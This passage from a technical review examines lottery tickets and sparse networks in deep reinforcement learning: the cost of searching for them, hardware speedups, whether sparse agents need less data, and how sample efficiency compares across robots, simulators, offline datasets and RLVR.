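|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 (dense: 92.1%) | 98.2% | 81.7% | 83.5% | 7.9 min | 78.7 min |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 74.0% | 68.3% | 7.9 min | 95.2 min |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 58.8% | 55.7% | 7.9 min | 108.3 min |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (dense: 74.8%) | 90.0% | 66.3% | 71.3% | 20.7 h | 35.2 h |

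The times include training the ticket. The search takes the same time at every sparsity, so its speed advantage over rewinding grows with sparsity, and at 99.3% it is 12 times as fast. But all these networks are far less accurate than the dense ones, so none is a ticket in the strict sense. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that their method can't match rewinding at the lower sparsities where tickets lose no accuracy.

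The search was tested only on image classifiers. It compares two networks' outputs on the same inputs and needs no labels, so an agent could in principle run it on stored observations without taking more environment steps. However, the dense agent's early policy would be a poor one to imitate.

In their active learning experiments, Tscheschner and colleagues reduce the compute needed to find a ticket by using training runs that have to happen anyway. In active learning, a model picks the unlabelled examples it would learn most from, people label them, and the model trains again from scratch on the larger set. Running a complete ticket search after every batch of labels would make the compute grow quadratically, so Tscheschner and colleagues prune once per batch and fine-tune briefly. The sparse model can also reduce the compute needed to scan the remaining unlabelled examples. Similarly,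 if a project retrains its agent several times for other reasons, each run would still take N steps, but the search would add almost none.

### Why GPUs gain little from scattered zeros

The figure of 4.5N for ten rounds applies only if the hardware skips every removed weight. GPUs are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers in parallel, but magnitude pruning leaves zeros scattered through those blocks in no pattern. To skip them, software must store the position of every surviving weight and fetch values from irregular places in memory, which can take longer than multiplying by the zeros. Removing whole units avoids this by making the blocks smaller, but usually reduces accuracy more at the same sparsity.

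N:M sparsity is a compromise in which at most N of every M consecutive weights are nonzero (this N is unrelated to the number of environment steps). Under 2:4 sparsity, each group of four has at most two nonzero weights, so every group takes the same amount of work and the hardware can find its weights in a predictable place. NVIDIA's GPUs have supported the 2:4 pattern since the Ampere generation.

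*RNM-TD3* applies such patterns to TD3 agents from the first training step. It keeps the N largest weights in each group, trains only those for several thousand steps, and then ranks the group again, so that a weight it had left out can return if an active one has shrunk below it. The tests covered four simulated robots with 11 runs each. The table gives the average score as a multiple of the dense agent's, with a dynamic method that leaves zeros in no pattern for comparison:

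| Task | N:M, 50% sparse | N:M, 75% | N:M, 87.5% | No pattern, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.14 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Humanoid | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.28 | 1.04 |
| Walker2d | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.18 |

Agents thus tolerate the regular pattern at 50% sparsity but perform much worse at 87.5%. The 14% gain on Ant is less certain than it looks, because the table reports the best of several patterns at each sparsity and the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors. The dense agent's scores on Ant averaged 4,453, with a standard deviation of 1,320.

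The speedup is so far theoretical. A sparsity pattern along the rows speeds up the forward pass, which calculates the network's output. Speeding up the backward pass, which calculates gradients, also requires a pattern along the columns. TD3 makes 7 forward and 2.5 backward passes per environment step. If all passes took equally long and 2:4 sparsity halved the time of the forward ones, the work per step would fall from the equivalent of 9.5 passes to 6. Training would then run about 1.6 times as fast, but it would need just as many environment steps.

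### The dispute over practical value

Jeffares and van der Schaar judge tickets impractical because finding one requires training the dense network first, the results depend strongly on training settings, and current hardware may be unable to turn sparsity into faster training. They quote a 2023 remark by Frankle, who was similarly unenthusiastic about tickets as a topic ("I just don't think its the most interesting problem out there") but added that the original paper still held lessons for how researchers do science.

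Despite their complaint, Jeffares and van der Schaar think the hypothesis improved researchers' understanding of how sparsity affects training. They say its central intuition, that a small subset of weights matters most, contributed to quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) and to methods that fine-tune only a few weights. They also credit it with some influence on the design of vision and language models. Its influence is hard to measure because most of these methods never search for a ticket, and pruning is decades older than the hypothesis.

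Developers who only want a small network to deploy have little reason to search for a ticket, since ordinary pruning produces a small network in a single run. Unlike pruning, a ticket could reduce computation from the start of training, but the search uses up that saving unless the ticket is reused for many tasks. For reinforcement learning agents, a fixed ticket may not be the best sparse network. In experiments with TD3 on three simulated robots, *RLx2* found that winning tickets performed worse than sparse networks whose connections changed during a single training run, although the tickets did well when the agents only had to copy an expert.

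## Whether sparse agents learn from less data

A sparse agent trained in a single run uses no environment steps to search for a winning ticket, so it would save data if it learned from fewer steps than a dense agent. Many papers report that sparse agents have better "sample efficiency", but they use the phrase to describe three different results.

### Three claims about a learning curve

A learning curve plots an agent's score against the environment steps it has taken. A sparse agent can finish a long run with a higher score, lead after a small fixed number of steps, or reach a chosen score in fewer steps. In this invented example, agent A has only the higher final score, agent B only the early lead, and agent C only the quicker route to 3,000 points:

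| Agent | Score at 100,000 steps | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | Steps to reach 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 500,000 |
| Sparse A | 500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 500,000 |
| Sparse B | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| Sparse C | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 200,000 |

For reaching a score of 3,000, agent A saves no data compared with the dense agent, and agent B needs twice as much. Agent C would save 300,000 steps, but a test that stopped at 100,000 steps or measured only the final score would show no difference between it and the dense agent.

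Most papers report only the score after a fixed number of steps, often a million. If the dense agent is still improving at that point, a sparse agent with a higher score has also reached the dense agent's score sooner. If the dense agent leveled off long before then, as in the table, the sparse agent's higher score isn't evidence that it learned faster.

### Short runs on Atari

In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent gets 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of human play. Obando-Ceron and colleagues, whose gradually pruned agents did well in longer runs, found that the same pruning did not improve two agents built for this benchmark. One was a version of DQN that also trains on slightly altered copies of its screen images, and the other was Data-Efficient Rainbow, a version of Rainbow retuned for short runs.

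When they trained the same two agents for 40 million frames, the pruned versions did significantly better. Each step covers four frames, so these runs were 100 times as long as before. (The paper's text gives 40 million interactions, which would make them 400 times as long, but the plot is labeled in frames.) In the DQN variant, part of the gain came from the dense agent getting worse during the long run while the pruned one held steady. These higher final scores, like agent A's, don't show that pruning saves data.

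The timing of the pruning may explain the null result at 100,000 steps. On the usual schedule, the network in a run that short is fully dense for the first 20,000 steps, when pruning can't yet speed up learning, and fully sparse only for the last 20,000.

Ma and colleagues tested random static masks, applied from the first training step, on Atari 100k with Data-Efficient Rainbow, using a convolutional network three times as wide as usual. Networks that were 40% or 80% sparse generally did better than the equally wide dense network with the same small amount of data, though the best sparsity varied between games. The dense baseline may have been weak, since widening a dense value-based agent often makes it worse. Ma and colleagues also caution that 100,000 steps may be too few to show what larger networks can do.

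### Million-step runs on simulated robots

Sokar and colleagues reported that their half-sparse SET agents matched dense ones in 40% to 50% fewer steps. *RNM-TD3* later tested SET on TD3, with a million steps per run. At 50% sparsity, the SET agents scored on average 4.5% more than the dense ones across four robots. Their 18% lead on Walker2d was about 2.3 standard errors, while the differences on the other three robots were all within 1.3 standard errors.

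The paper's own agents, whose masks change but keep a regular N:M pattern, did slightly better at the same sparsity. They scored 6% more than the dense agents on average, though this figure uses the best of several patterns for each robot. Fixed N:M masks scored between 0.94 and 1.05 times as much as the dense agent, and RLx2's method of regrowing connections scored between 0.93 and 0.99 times as much. The test left out RLx2's other changes to TD3 to isolate the effect of sparsity. The comparison doesn't count the steps to a target score, so a sparse agent could have learned faster and then leveled off. But it gives little reason to expect that sparsity greatly reduces the data needed by ordinary agents with 256 units per layer.

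Sparsity helps more in wide networks, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments with SimBa. They found a similar effect in agents that see a simulated robot through images. On two tasks, widening a dense critic improved the score gradually, and making the wide critic 80% sparse improved it much more. These are again scores at a fixed budget, here 2 million steps.

### Agents that use each step once

A streaming agent learns from each step as it arrives, then discards it. It needs no replay buffer, but it usually learns slowly because it can't reuse old experience.

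Ma and colleagues trained a streaming actor-critic agent on Ant and Walker2d for 2 million steps, with five runs per setting. They compared static masks with SparseInit, in which most weights start at zero but training can change all of them, so the network gradually becomes denser. Both made the agent learn significantly faster.

The SparseInit result shows that an agent doesn't have to stay sparse to benefit, so in streaming agents the gain probably comes from early training. Sparsity may help by reducing gradient interference, where one update undoes another. An agent with a replay buffer can repair the damage by revisiting old steps, but a streaming agent can't. Ma and colleagues measured weaker interference in sparse SAC agents, but they report no such measurement for their streaming experiments.

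A streaming agent learns from each environment step only once and can't make up for slow learning by training more on stored data. A method that lets it learn in fewer updates therefore also reduces the number of environment steps it needs. Faster training most clearly saves data in this setting, though the evidence comes from only two robots.

### Small fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a fixed record of play without taking any steps of its own. It is therefore more sample-efficient if it reaches the same score from a smaller record.

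Arnob, Plis and colleagues (2021), in *Single-Shot Pruning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pruned agents before training with SNIP and GraSP, using only 100 or 200 recorded steps to choose each mask. The agents then learned from expert play on three simulated robots. With 95% of the weights removed, behavior cloning kept its score on all three robots. BCQ, an offline algorithm that avoids actions unlike those in the recorded data, kept its score on all but Hopper. The dense and sparse agents trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment doesn't show that sparse agents need less data. The researchers warn that the data came from a single source, and that a mask chosen once may not work if the data change.

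Obando-Ceron and colleagues' offline agents don't settle the question either. Their 5% sample of recorded Atari play still held millions of steps.

Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup (2025), in *Sparse-Reg*, trained on 5,000 to 100,000 recorded steps, while standard benchmarks for offline learning have a million or more. Their method keeps the weights with the highest SNIP scores and ranks all the weights again every 5,000 updates for the first 200,000 of a million updates. Removed weights can return, and the method never resets the surviving ones, so the result isn't a lottery ticket.

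With 5,000 or 10,000 steps of expert play, sparsity raised the average score of all three offline algorithms on all three robots. For example, 10,000 steps took IQL, one of the three, from 218 to 8,522 on HalfCheetah and from 224 to 4,928 on Walker2d. The next table shows IQL's average score on HalfCheetah over five runs as the size of the record and the sparsity vary:

| Recorded steps | 99% sparse | 95% | 75% | 50% | 20% |
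|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 109 | 2,455 | −323 | −17 | −183 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 8,522 | 92 | −280 | −280 |
| 50,000 | 52 | 9,939 | 10,645 | 8,538 | 6,686 |
| 100,000 | 544 | 10,574 | 11,117 | 10,988 | 10,728 |

This is the clearest case of a sparse agent needing less data for the same score. The 95% sparse agent scored higher with 10,000 steps than the 20% sparse agent did with 50,000, so it needed at most a fifth of the data to match that score. The advantage shrank with more data, and at 100,000 steps the best sparsity level scored less than 4% higher than the lowest level.

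Arnob and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting, where a network learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. They tested this with behavior cloning, training on 50,000 recorded steps and holding back 200,000 more. As the dense network trained, its error kept falling on the training steps but rose on the held-back steps. A penalty on large weights only partly fixed this. The sparse network had the lowest error on the held-back steps.

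Having fewer weights doesn't by itself explain the gain. On HalfCheetah, a dense actor with 64 units per layer has about 5,600 weights, and a 95% sparse actor with 256 units keeps about 3,600. With 5,000 steps, the small dense agent scored 181 and the sparse one scored 2,455. Sparsity also beat four other common ways to limit overfitting, including dropout and layer normalization, on the two robots used for that comparison.

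The method is harder to use than these scores suggest, because the right sparsity depends on the size of the record. With 10,000 steps, 95% sparsity scored 8,522 and 75% scored 92. Arnob and colleagues chose their settings by running the trained agents in the simulator, which someone who has only the record can't do. The gain also depends on which policy produced the record. On HalfCheetah, with 5,000 steps from a mediocre policy, dense IQL scored 3,699 and sparse IQL scored 4,473. The paper also reports gains on mixed records, but its Hopper results for these match the HalfCheetah results digit for digit, so the Hopper figures are probably a copying error.

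### Inputs full of noise

Sparsity also helps when inputs are noisy and training steps are limited. As described earlier, Grooten and colleagues padded robots' observations with random numbers and gave the agent a sparse first layer whose connections changed during training. After a million steps with noise making up 90% of the input, dense TD3 scored 817 on Humanoid and the sparse version scored 4,968. On HalfCheetah the scores were 9,453 and 11,086. A version with 95% of all its weights removed still scored 4,806 on Humanoid, but only 8,358 on HalfCheetah, below the dense agent.

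The size of the first layer helps explain the gap. With 90% noise, 3,384 of Humanoid's 3,760 inputs are noise. In a dense layer of 256 units, about 866,000 weights connect to noise, and training has to shrink them before the noise stops disturbing the agent. An 80% sparse layer starts with about 173,000 such weights, and the algorithm can delete them and add new connections elsewhere. Grooten and colleagues hypothesize that moving a connection is easier than retraining a dense layer's weights. In their networks, connections did shift from the noise to the real inputs during training.

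Part of the gain comes from sparsity alone. On Humanoid, an agent with a frozen random mask still beat dense TD3 but did significantly worse than one whose connections could change during training. The sparse agents kept their lead when the noise imitated the distribution of the real inputs, although both sparse and dense agents did worse than with ordinary noise.

In a harder test, Grooten and colleagues shuffled the order of the inputs every million steps without telling the agent, so it had to find the useful inputs again. When 95% of the inputs were noise, the sparse agents recovered faster than the dense ones on all four robots. The difference in recovery speed is close to a direct measure of data saved, because both agents have to relearn the same task after each shuffle.

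### What the theory proves

Zhang and colleagues, a different group from those named earlier, derived how much data a pruned network needs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Why Lottery Ticket Wins?*, studied a network with one hidden layer of K units. A hidden "oracle" network of the same kind produces the correct answer for each input x:

y = (1/K) Σⱼ max(0, wⱼ · x) + noise

Here wⱼ holds the weights of unit j, most of them zero. A second network, the learner, has to recover these weights from examples, using only the connections allowed by a mask fixed in advance. The theorem assumes that the mask includes every connection the oracle uses, though it may include extra ones. The inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

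Under these assumptions, the learner recovers the oracle's weights to within a small error ε if the number of examples is at least

N = C K⁶ r̃ log q log(1/ε)

where C is a constant and q sets the chance of success. The quantity r̃ lies between one-eighth of the average number of inputs each unit keeps and that average. For a given number of units, the data needed therefore grows in proportion to the weights that remain. Earlier bounds grew with the full number of inputs. If there are 500 inputs and the mask keeps 50 per unit, the pruned network needs roughly a tenth of the examples. The formula is useful for such ratios but not for actual counts, since K⁶ is a million for a network with just ten units.

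In the proof, the error surface near the correct weights is shaped like a bowl, and training that starts inside the bowl reaches the solution. Pruning helps because the bowl is wider when each unit has fewer weights. The starting point comes from a separate calculation on the data rather than from a ticket's original random weights, so the proof supports the value of a good mask but doesn't address lucky starting weights.

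Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments in settings their assumptions don't cover. Masks that contained only 85% to 90% of the oracle's connections still reduced the data needed. With iterative magnitude pruning on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, some pruned networks trained on fewer images beat dense networks trained on more. Pruning too much removed the benefit. In a test where each oracle unit used 20 of 100 inputs, the error became large when they pruned more than 80% of the learner's weights.

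### How far the theory applies to an agent

The assumption of fixed correct answers holds for behavior cloning, where the answers are the expert's actions, but not for a critic, which learns from its own estimates. An agent trained with a critic has no fixed set of weights to recover while those estimates are changing.

An agent that gathers its own data also breaks the assumption of independent inputs. Its successive observations are nearly identical, so a thousand steps in a row hold much less information than a thousand independent examples. Sampling at random from a replay buffer reduces the correlation, but the buffer still contains only situations that the agent's policies have reached. An offline agent's data is also correlated, but it doesn't change during training.

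The requirement of one hidden layer is probably the least serious, since experiments with deeper image classifiers suggest the same result. The mask is a bigger problem because, although Zhang and colleagues prove that magnitude pruning can find a suitable one given enough examples, an agent needs extra environment steps to find it.

A random mask almost never meets the theorem's condition. If a unit needs 20 particular inputs and the mask keeps a tenth of all connections at random, the chance of keeping all 20 is 0.1²⁰, so the theorem can't explain why random static masks work in large agents, where many units may be able to do the same job. People can also misjudge which mask will work. Davelouis and colleagues expected patches of neighboring pixels to suit MinAtar's Breakout, because the ball's last position predicts its next one, but those patches did worst.

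The condition is easier to meet when most inputs are noise, because the mask has to keep enough connections to the real inputs, and an algorithm that moves connections can find those inputs as it learns. This may be why the largest gains among agents that gather their own data come from Grooten and colleagues' experiments.

The theorem also leaves out exploration. It gives the number of examples needed to fit a function, assuming they are informative. Suppose an agent needs 80,000 steps to find its first reward and another 20,000 to learn from what it found. Halving the data needed for fitting would save only 10,000 steps, or 10% of the total.

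### Why the gains are uneven

Sparsity reduces how much a network has to learn from its data, but it doesn't directly bring the agent better data. It should therefore save the most data when the agent already has informative experience and a dense network makes poor use of it. The results from small offline records and noisy robots fit this account. In the offline experiments, the best share of weights to keep also rose with the size of the record, as the theory predicts, from 5% at 10,000 steps to 25% at 50,000. Both grew fivefold, but the experiments tested only five sparsity levels, so the exact match may be a coincidence.

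The Atari 100k results are harder to explain, because these agents also have little data and so should overfit. One possible explanation is that, unlike offline agents, they keep collecting data. If an online agent overestimates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor reward and can correct the mistake. An offline agent can't do this, so overfitting can do lasting damage. Exploration and the late start of gradual pruning are other possible causes. Testing static masks, gradual pruning and no pruning on the same Atari 100k agents, each at its best width, would separate the effect of timing from the rest.

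The data savings for ordinary online agents are also still poorly measured. Apart from Sokar and colleagues' claim, the online comparisons mostly report scores after a fixed number of steps, often against dense networks that are too wide or untuned for short runs. A stronger test would tune the sparse and dense agents separately for the same small number of steps, then count the steps each needs to reach several target scores.

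## What better sample efficiency would mean for deep reinforcement learning

Sparse agents have needed less data mainly when they learned from small fixed datasets or noisy inputs. The value of this saving depends on how hard samples are to obtain, which varies greatly between a robot, a simulator, a stored dataset and a language model.

Standard deep reinforcement learning methods usually train on 200 million frames of an Atari game, about 38.5 days of play at 60 frames a second. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only 400,000 frames, or 1.85 hours, which is about how long a person needs to become reasonably good, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Collecting 200 million frames doesn't actually take 38.5 days, because an emulator runs a game much faster than the original console did. A physical robot has to collect its data in real time,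 so a million steps at 20 steps a second take about 14 hours.

### When saving steps saves time

Suppose an environment step takes time c, a training update takes time u, and the agent's replay ratio is ρ. If it alternates between acting and learning, a run of N steps takes

N(c + ρu)

Many sample-efficient methods reduce the number of environment steps (N) by making more updates per step (ρ). Suppose each update takes 5 milliseconds, and a standard agent needs a million steps with one update per step. A second agent needs half as many steps but makes four updates per step. It therefore makes twice as many updates, which take 10,000 seconds instead of 5,000.

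| Where the agent acts | Time per step | Standard agent | Agent with half the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 50 ms | 15.3 hours | 9.7 hours |
| Fast simulator | 0.05 ms | 84 minutes | 167 minutes |

The same method saves more than five hours on the robot but doubles the training time in the simulator. The two agents take equally long to train when a step takes 10 milliseconds. A robot can also learn while it moves, so part of the update time overlaps with the movement, which favors the second agent further.

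### Four settings

The next table shows what a twofold or tenfold gain in sample efficiency would save if the number of updates stayed the same, so that the savings came only from collecting less data. The robot and simulator each take a million steps at the speeds above.

| Setting | Cost of the data | Half the data | A tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 14 hours of robot time | 7 hours | 1.4 hours |
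| Fast simulator | 50 seconds of simulation | 25 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Fixed record | Already paid | Same score from half the record | Same score from a tenth |
| RLVR | 49% to 90% of training time | Training 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast | 1.8 to 5.3 times as fast |

Physical robots would gain the most from better sample efficiency, because every attempt takes time, wears the machine and usually needs a supervisor. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained robots on four precise tasks, such as driving a small screw and plugging in an Ethernet cable, and a person marked every attempt as a success or a failure. The robots practiced each task for between 15 minutes and 5 hours, not counting resets and other overhead. That overhead can be large. On the Ethernet task, collecting five minutes of data on the hard part took about 40 minutes. Better sample efficiency would reduce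 much of this overhead too, because fewer attempts would mean fewer resets.

Before practice began, operators recorded 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task by steering the robot. If a task needed ten hours of demonstrations and five of practice, a tenfold gain in sample efficiency during practice alone would cut the total from 15 hours to 10.5, of which 10 would be demonstrations.

**Fast simulators.** A modern simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WarpSAC* that this changes which methods work, because most standard safeguards date from a time when data were scarce. They tested three design choices on top of an existing agent called FlashSAC. Limiting the size of the weights helped when the replay buffer covered few situations, but made it harder to fit good value estimates when data were plentiful. Favoring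 recent experience helped in both cases. The usual precaution of training two critics and using the lower estimate was unnecessary in some simulated manipulation tasks.

An agent designed for plentiful data, which drops the weight limit and the second critic, raised the success rate on a box-carrying task from 19.8% to 96.4%. In fast simulators, then, better sample efficiency saves little time by itself, and a method designed for scarce data can hurt performance. The same might apply to sparsity, whose advantage in offline agents nearly vanished as the dataset grew.

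Some datasets, such as a hospital's treatment records or a factory's old logs, can't grow on demand. A tenfold gain in sample efficiency would make it possible to learn from records a tenth of the size now needed, though it wouldn't shorten data collection. Tuning is often the obstacle. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares offline methods on dozens of Atari games and summarizes each method by its best quarter of settings, which someone with only the recorded data couldn't identify.

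In RLVR, a sample is an answer that the language model writes, so collecting data and spending computation are nearly the same thing. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that writing answers took up 49% of each training step on an ordinary workload and 58% when the model reasoned at length, and it cites other measurements above 90%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that the share was at least half for a 1.5-billion-weight model, and that the time spent writing answers grew roughly in proportion to their number.

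Part of this work is wasted on groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, from which GRPO learns nothing. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, a group of eight will be all correct with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. POPO, the method in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026), replaces such groups with useful ones from recent steps and corrects for their having been written by a slightly older model. It matched the best existing method with substantially fewer new answers. The table assumes this kind of reuse, which saves writing time but not training time. If the model needed fewer answers and trained on each only once, the time saved would be nearly proportional to the reduction in answers. Sparse updates have so far saved memory without changing the number of answers needed.

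### How agents came to need less data

Researchers began by training more on each step. DQN makes one update for every four steps, a replay ratio of 0.25. Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), an Atari agent from 2023, does best at a ratio of 8, which means 800,000 updates over its 100,000 steps. That is about a sixteenth as many updates as DQN makes in a full-length run, with one five-hundredth of the data.

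Raising the replay ratio without changing anything else causes problems. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tracks one symptom with a "spike ratio", the largest absolute weight in a layer divided by the 99th percentile of the layer's absolute weights. As the replay ratio rose from 1 to 4, the spikes grew faster, so a few weights came to dominate their layers. The paper links this to lost plasticity. BBF deals with the problem by resetting part of its network at regular intervals, while the 2026 agent resets a layer only when its spike ratio passes a threshold.

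BBF also uses a much larger network than earlier Atari agents, with about 39 million weights. It can train this network only with several other techniques, including resets, a penalty on large weights, and an extra task of predicting its own future features. In agents for simulated robots, SimBa's design also helps make larger networks trainable.

Model-based agents save data in another way. They train a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next, and then learn from its predictions. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes how the agent uses real steps only to train the model and does its long trial and error inside the model, without taking more real steps. DreamerV3 trains its policy on simulated play, while EfficientZero (2021) searches through predicted futures before each move.

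Pretraining brings in knowledge from other data. Xu and colleagues froze a robot model that had been trained on many kinds of demonstrations and compressed its internal signals into one short vector, the "RL token". They then trained a small actor and critic that receive this vector and the frozen model's proposed action. A penalty keeps the actor close to the proposal, so it adjusts a decent movement instead of starting from scratch. When they replaced the RL token with features from an ordinary image network, the number of successful insertions per ten minutes halved. Removing the penalty hurt performance even more.

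### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Scores on Atari 100k are usually human-normalized:

score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

A score of 1 is therefore human level. Results vary so much between the 26 games that researchers prefer the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of all runs. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) set the record for agents that learn in a world model without searching ahead. Its agent, EASimulus, predicts both the picture and where it is about to change. The agent in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* has no world model. It trains several value networks and uses one to choose the best next action and another to estimate its value, which reduces overestimation. The table adds two older agents, with figures from *MINT* (2026).

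| Agent | IQM | Median | Mean | Runs per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.020 | 1.116 | 1.945 | 3 |
| BBF (2023) | 1.034 | 0.883 | 2.232 | 50 |
| EASimulus (January 2026) | 1.004 | 0.773 | 1.818 | 5 |
| Several value networks (August 2026) | 1.070 | 1.045 | 1.799 | Several |

After three years, the best of these agents has an IQM only 3.5% higher than BBF's. Peng and colleagues call theirs the first model-based agent with a superhuman IQM, but EfficientZero, which also learns a model, already had an IQM of 1.020. Neither 2026 paper compares its agent with EfficientZero V2 (2024), which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling* still called the state of the art in July 2025.

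Progress in simulated robot control has been faster. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) improved BMPC, a 2025 agent that plans with a world model. A planner tends to find action sequences that look good only because the model is wrong about them. EfficientTDMPC counters this by predicting each sequence with four separately initialized models, estimating its value after each step up to the sixth, and averaging the estimates. On 42 tasks it reached BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer environment steps.

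The hardest of these tasks involve simulated dogs and humanoids. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) argues that planners lose information when they pass their choice to the usual kind of policy, a bell curve over each joint's movement. The planner picks the best of a few sampled actions, and training then widens the curve to cover that action, which makes movements jittery. The paper's agent, EZ-IGP, instead divides each joint's range into 31 bins and learns a probability for each. After a million steps, it scored 613 out of 1,000 on Dog Run and 369 on Humanoid Run, compared with 406 and 259 for its predecessor, EZ-M. On another benchmark, EZ-IGP fell behind the best rival on crawling, sitting and balancing tasks.

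Real-robot results come from different tasks and laboratories, so they can't be ranked against each other. Xu and colleagues' robots became up to three times as fast on the hardest part of a task, and their success rate on screw installation rose from 20% to 65%. On the Ethernet task, half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every human demonstration. *WorldSample* (2026) adds steps generated by a world model to a robot's real experience. This cut computation by 59%, from 56,000 training steps to 23,000. Time on the robot matters more to someone waiting for it, and that fell by only 23%, from 83 minutes to 64.

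### What the savings cost in computation

Most of these methods save data by computing more. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF together and used their average value estimate, which is less noisy than a single one. On Atari 100k, with a replay ratio of 2, they compared this ensemble with one BBF agent and with a single network widened to about the same total size:

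| Agent | Weights | IQM | Training time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF, five times as wide | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.0 |
| Five BBF agents | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.1 |

The ensemble gained 14% using eight times the computation. BBF scores about 1.03 at its usual replay ratio of 8, so making four times as many updates may have been a better use of extra computation than training five agents. However, the two figures come from different experiments, and Feigenbaum and colleagues expect the ensemble to gain from a higher ratio too.

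World models can take far more computation. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports the time to train one agent on one Atari 100k game on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. DreamerV3 took 4 to 4.5 hours. DIAMOND, which generates its imagined frames with a diffusion model, took 145 to 150 hours, or about 80 hours of computation per hour of play. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, DIAMOND's IQM is 0.641 and DreamerV3's is 0.521, so DIAMOND scores 23% higher with about 35 times the computation.

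EfficientTDMPC shows that better sample efficiency doesn't have to require more computation. Its extra models slow it down, but Evers and colleagues found that BMPC spent most of its training time replanning old steps, and that an eighth as much replanning worked nearly as well. EfficientTDMPC took 47 minutes to train per 100,000 steps, against BMPC's 45. Since it needed 57% fewer steps, it reached BMPC's performance with less than half the computation. A robot acting 20 times a second would take 83 minutes to collect 100,000 steps, so training could keep up with it.

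Sparse networks could reduce the computation these methods need. The five-agent ensemble evaluates 25 networks to set the targets for each training step, because each copy's targets depend on all five copies. To choose each action, EfficientTDMPC scores 512 candidate six-step sequences with four models and refines them at least six times, which takes more than 70,000 predictions. All of this is forward computation, which is the easier part to speed up with 2:4 sparsity.

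If sparsity made updates 1.6 times as fast, the theoretical speedup for TD3, the agent that needs half the data in the invented example would finish its robot run in 8.7 hours instead of 9.7. In the simulator it would take 105 minutes instead of 167, still longer than the standard dense agent's 84. Sparse updates would therefore help most where data-saving methods are already worthwhile but computation takes up much of the run.

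Caution is warranted because gradual pruning brought no gain on Atari 100k and its advantage shrank as the replay ratio rose. None of the sparse agents described earlier planned with a world model, so nobody knows whether a sparse one would stay accurate enough over many predicted steps. Planning is a hard test of accuracy because it tends to select actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good.

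### What the benchmark scores leave out

Of the four agents above, the August 2026 agent has the highest IQM on Atari, EfficientZero the highest median and BBF the highest mean. The mean depends heavily on a few easy games. EASimulus scores about eight times human level on Breakout and seven times on Krull, and these two games account for almost a third of its mean. It reaches only 3% of human level on Seaquest and 0.1% on Private Eye. The 26 games also exclude those that need advanced exploration or memory, so a high score is weak evidence of how well an agent would do when it must search a long time for its first reward.

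An agent's ranking can also depend on when its performance is measured. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) ranks agents on ten games over 200 million frames. Two older agents, Rainbow and IQN, swap places when the ranking uses the average over the whole run instead of the last tenth. The whole-run average rewards fast learning, so it is closer to a measure of sample efficiency.

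Many results come from only a few runs. Evers and colleagues used four per task in their main experiments, and *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), which introduced EZ-M, used three. Some of the comparisons behind EZ-IGP's design used two. EZ-IGP's scores on the dog and humanoid tasks are the highest return each run reached, averaged across runs. If a run has 20 evaluations with independent noise of standard deviation s around a constant level, its highest will be about 1.9s above that level on average. Reporting the highest return favors erratic agents, but EZ-IGP's runs agreed closely, so this probably doesn't explain its lead. It still makes the scores hard to compare with averages in other papers.

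Published baselines also differ. BBF's IQM is 1.034 in *MINT*, 1.045 in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* and 0.84 in Feigenbaum and colleagues' runs at a lower replay ratio. The choice of baseline can therefore produce a difference as large as a new agent's lead of a few hundredths. *MINT* warns that its own comparison with BBF is not matched, because MINT has five runs per game and BBF has 50.

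The step count also omits tuning. Evers and colleagues trained agents with and without a penalty on uncertain plans, on eight of the benchmark's tasks with eight runs each. The penalty helped on tasks that can end early and did not help on others, so they used it only on the first kind. At the usual budgets, that experiment alone takes about 102 million steps, or 59 days at 20 steps a second, to choose one setting for agents whose reported step counts are a million or fewer. This is harmless in simulation, but for a real robot, someone would have to carry the settings over from simulation or run the search on the robot.

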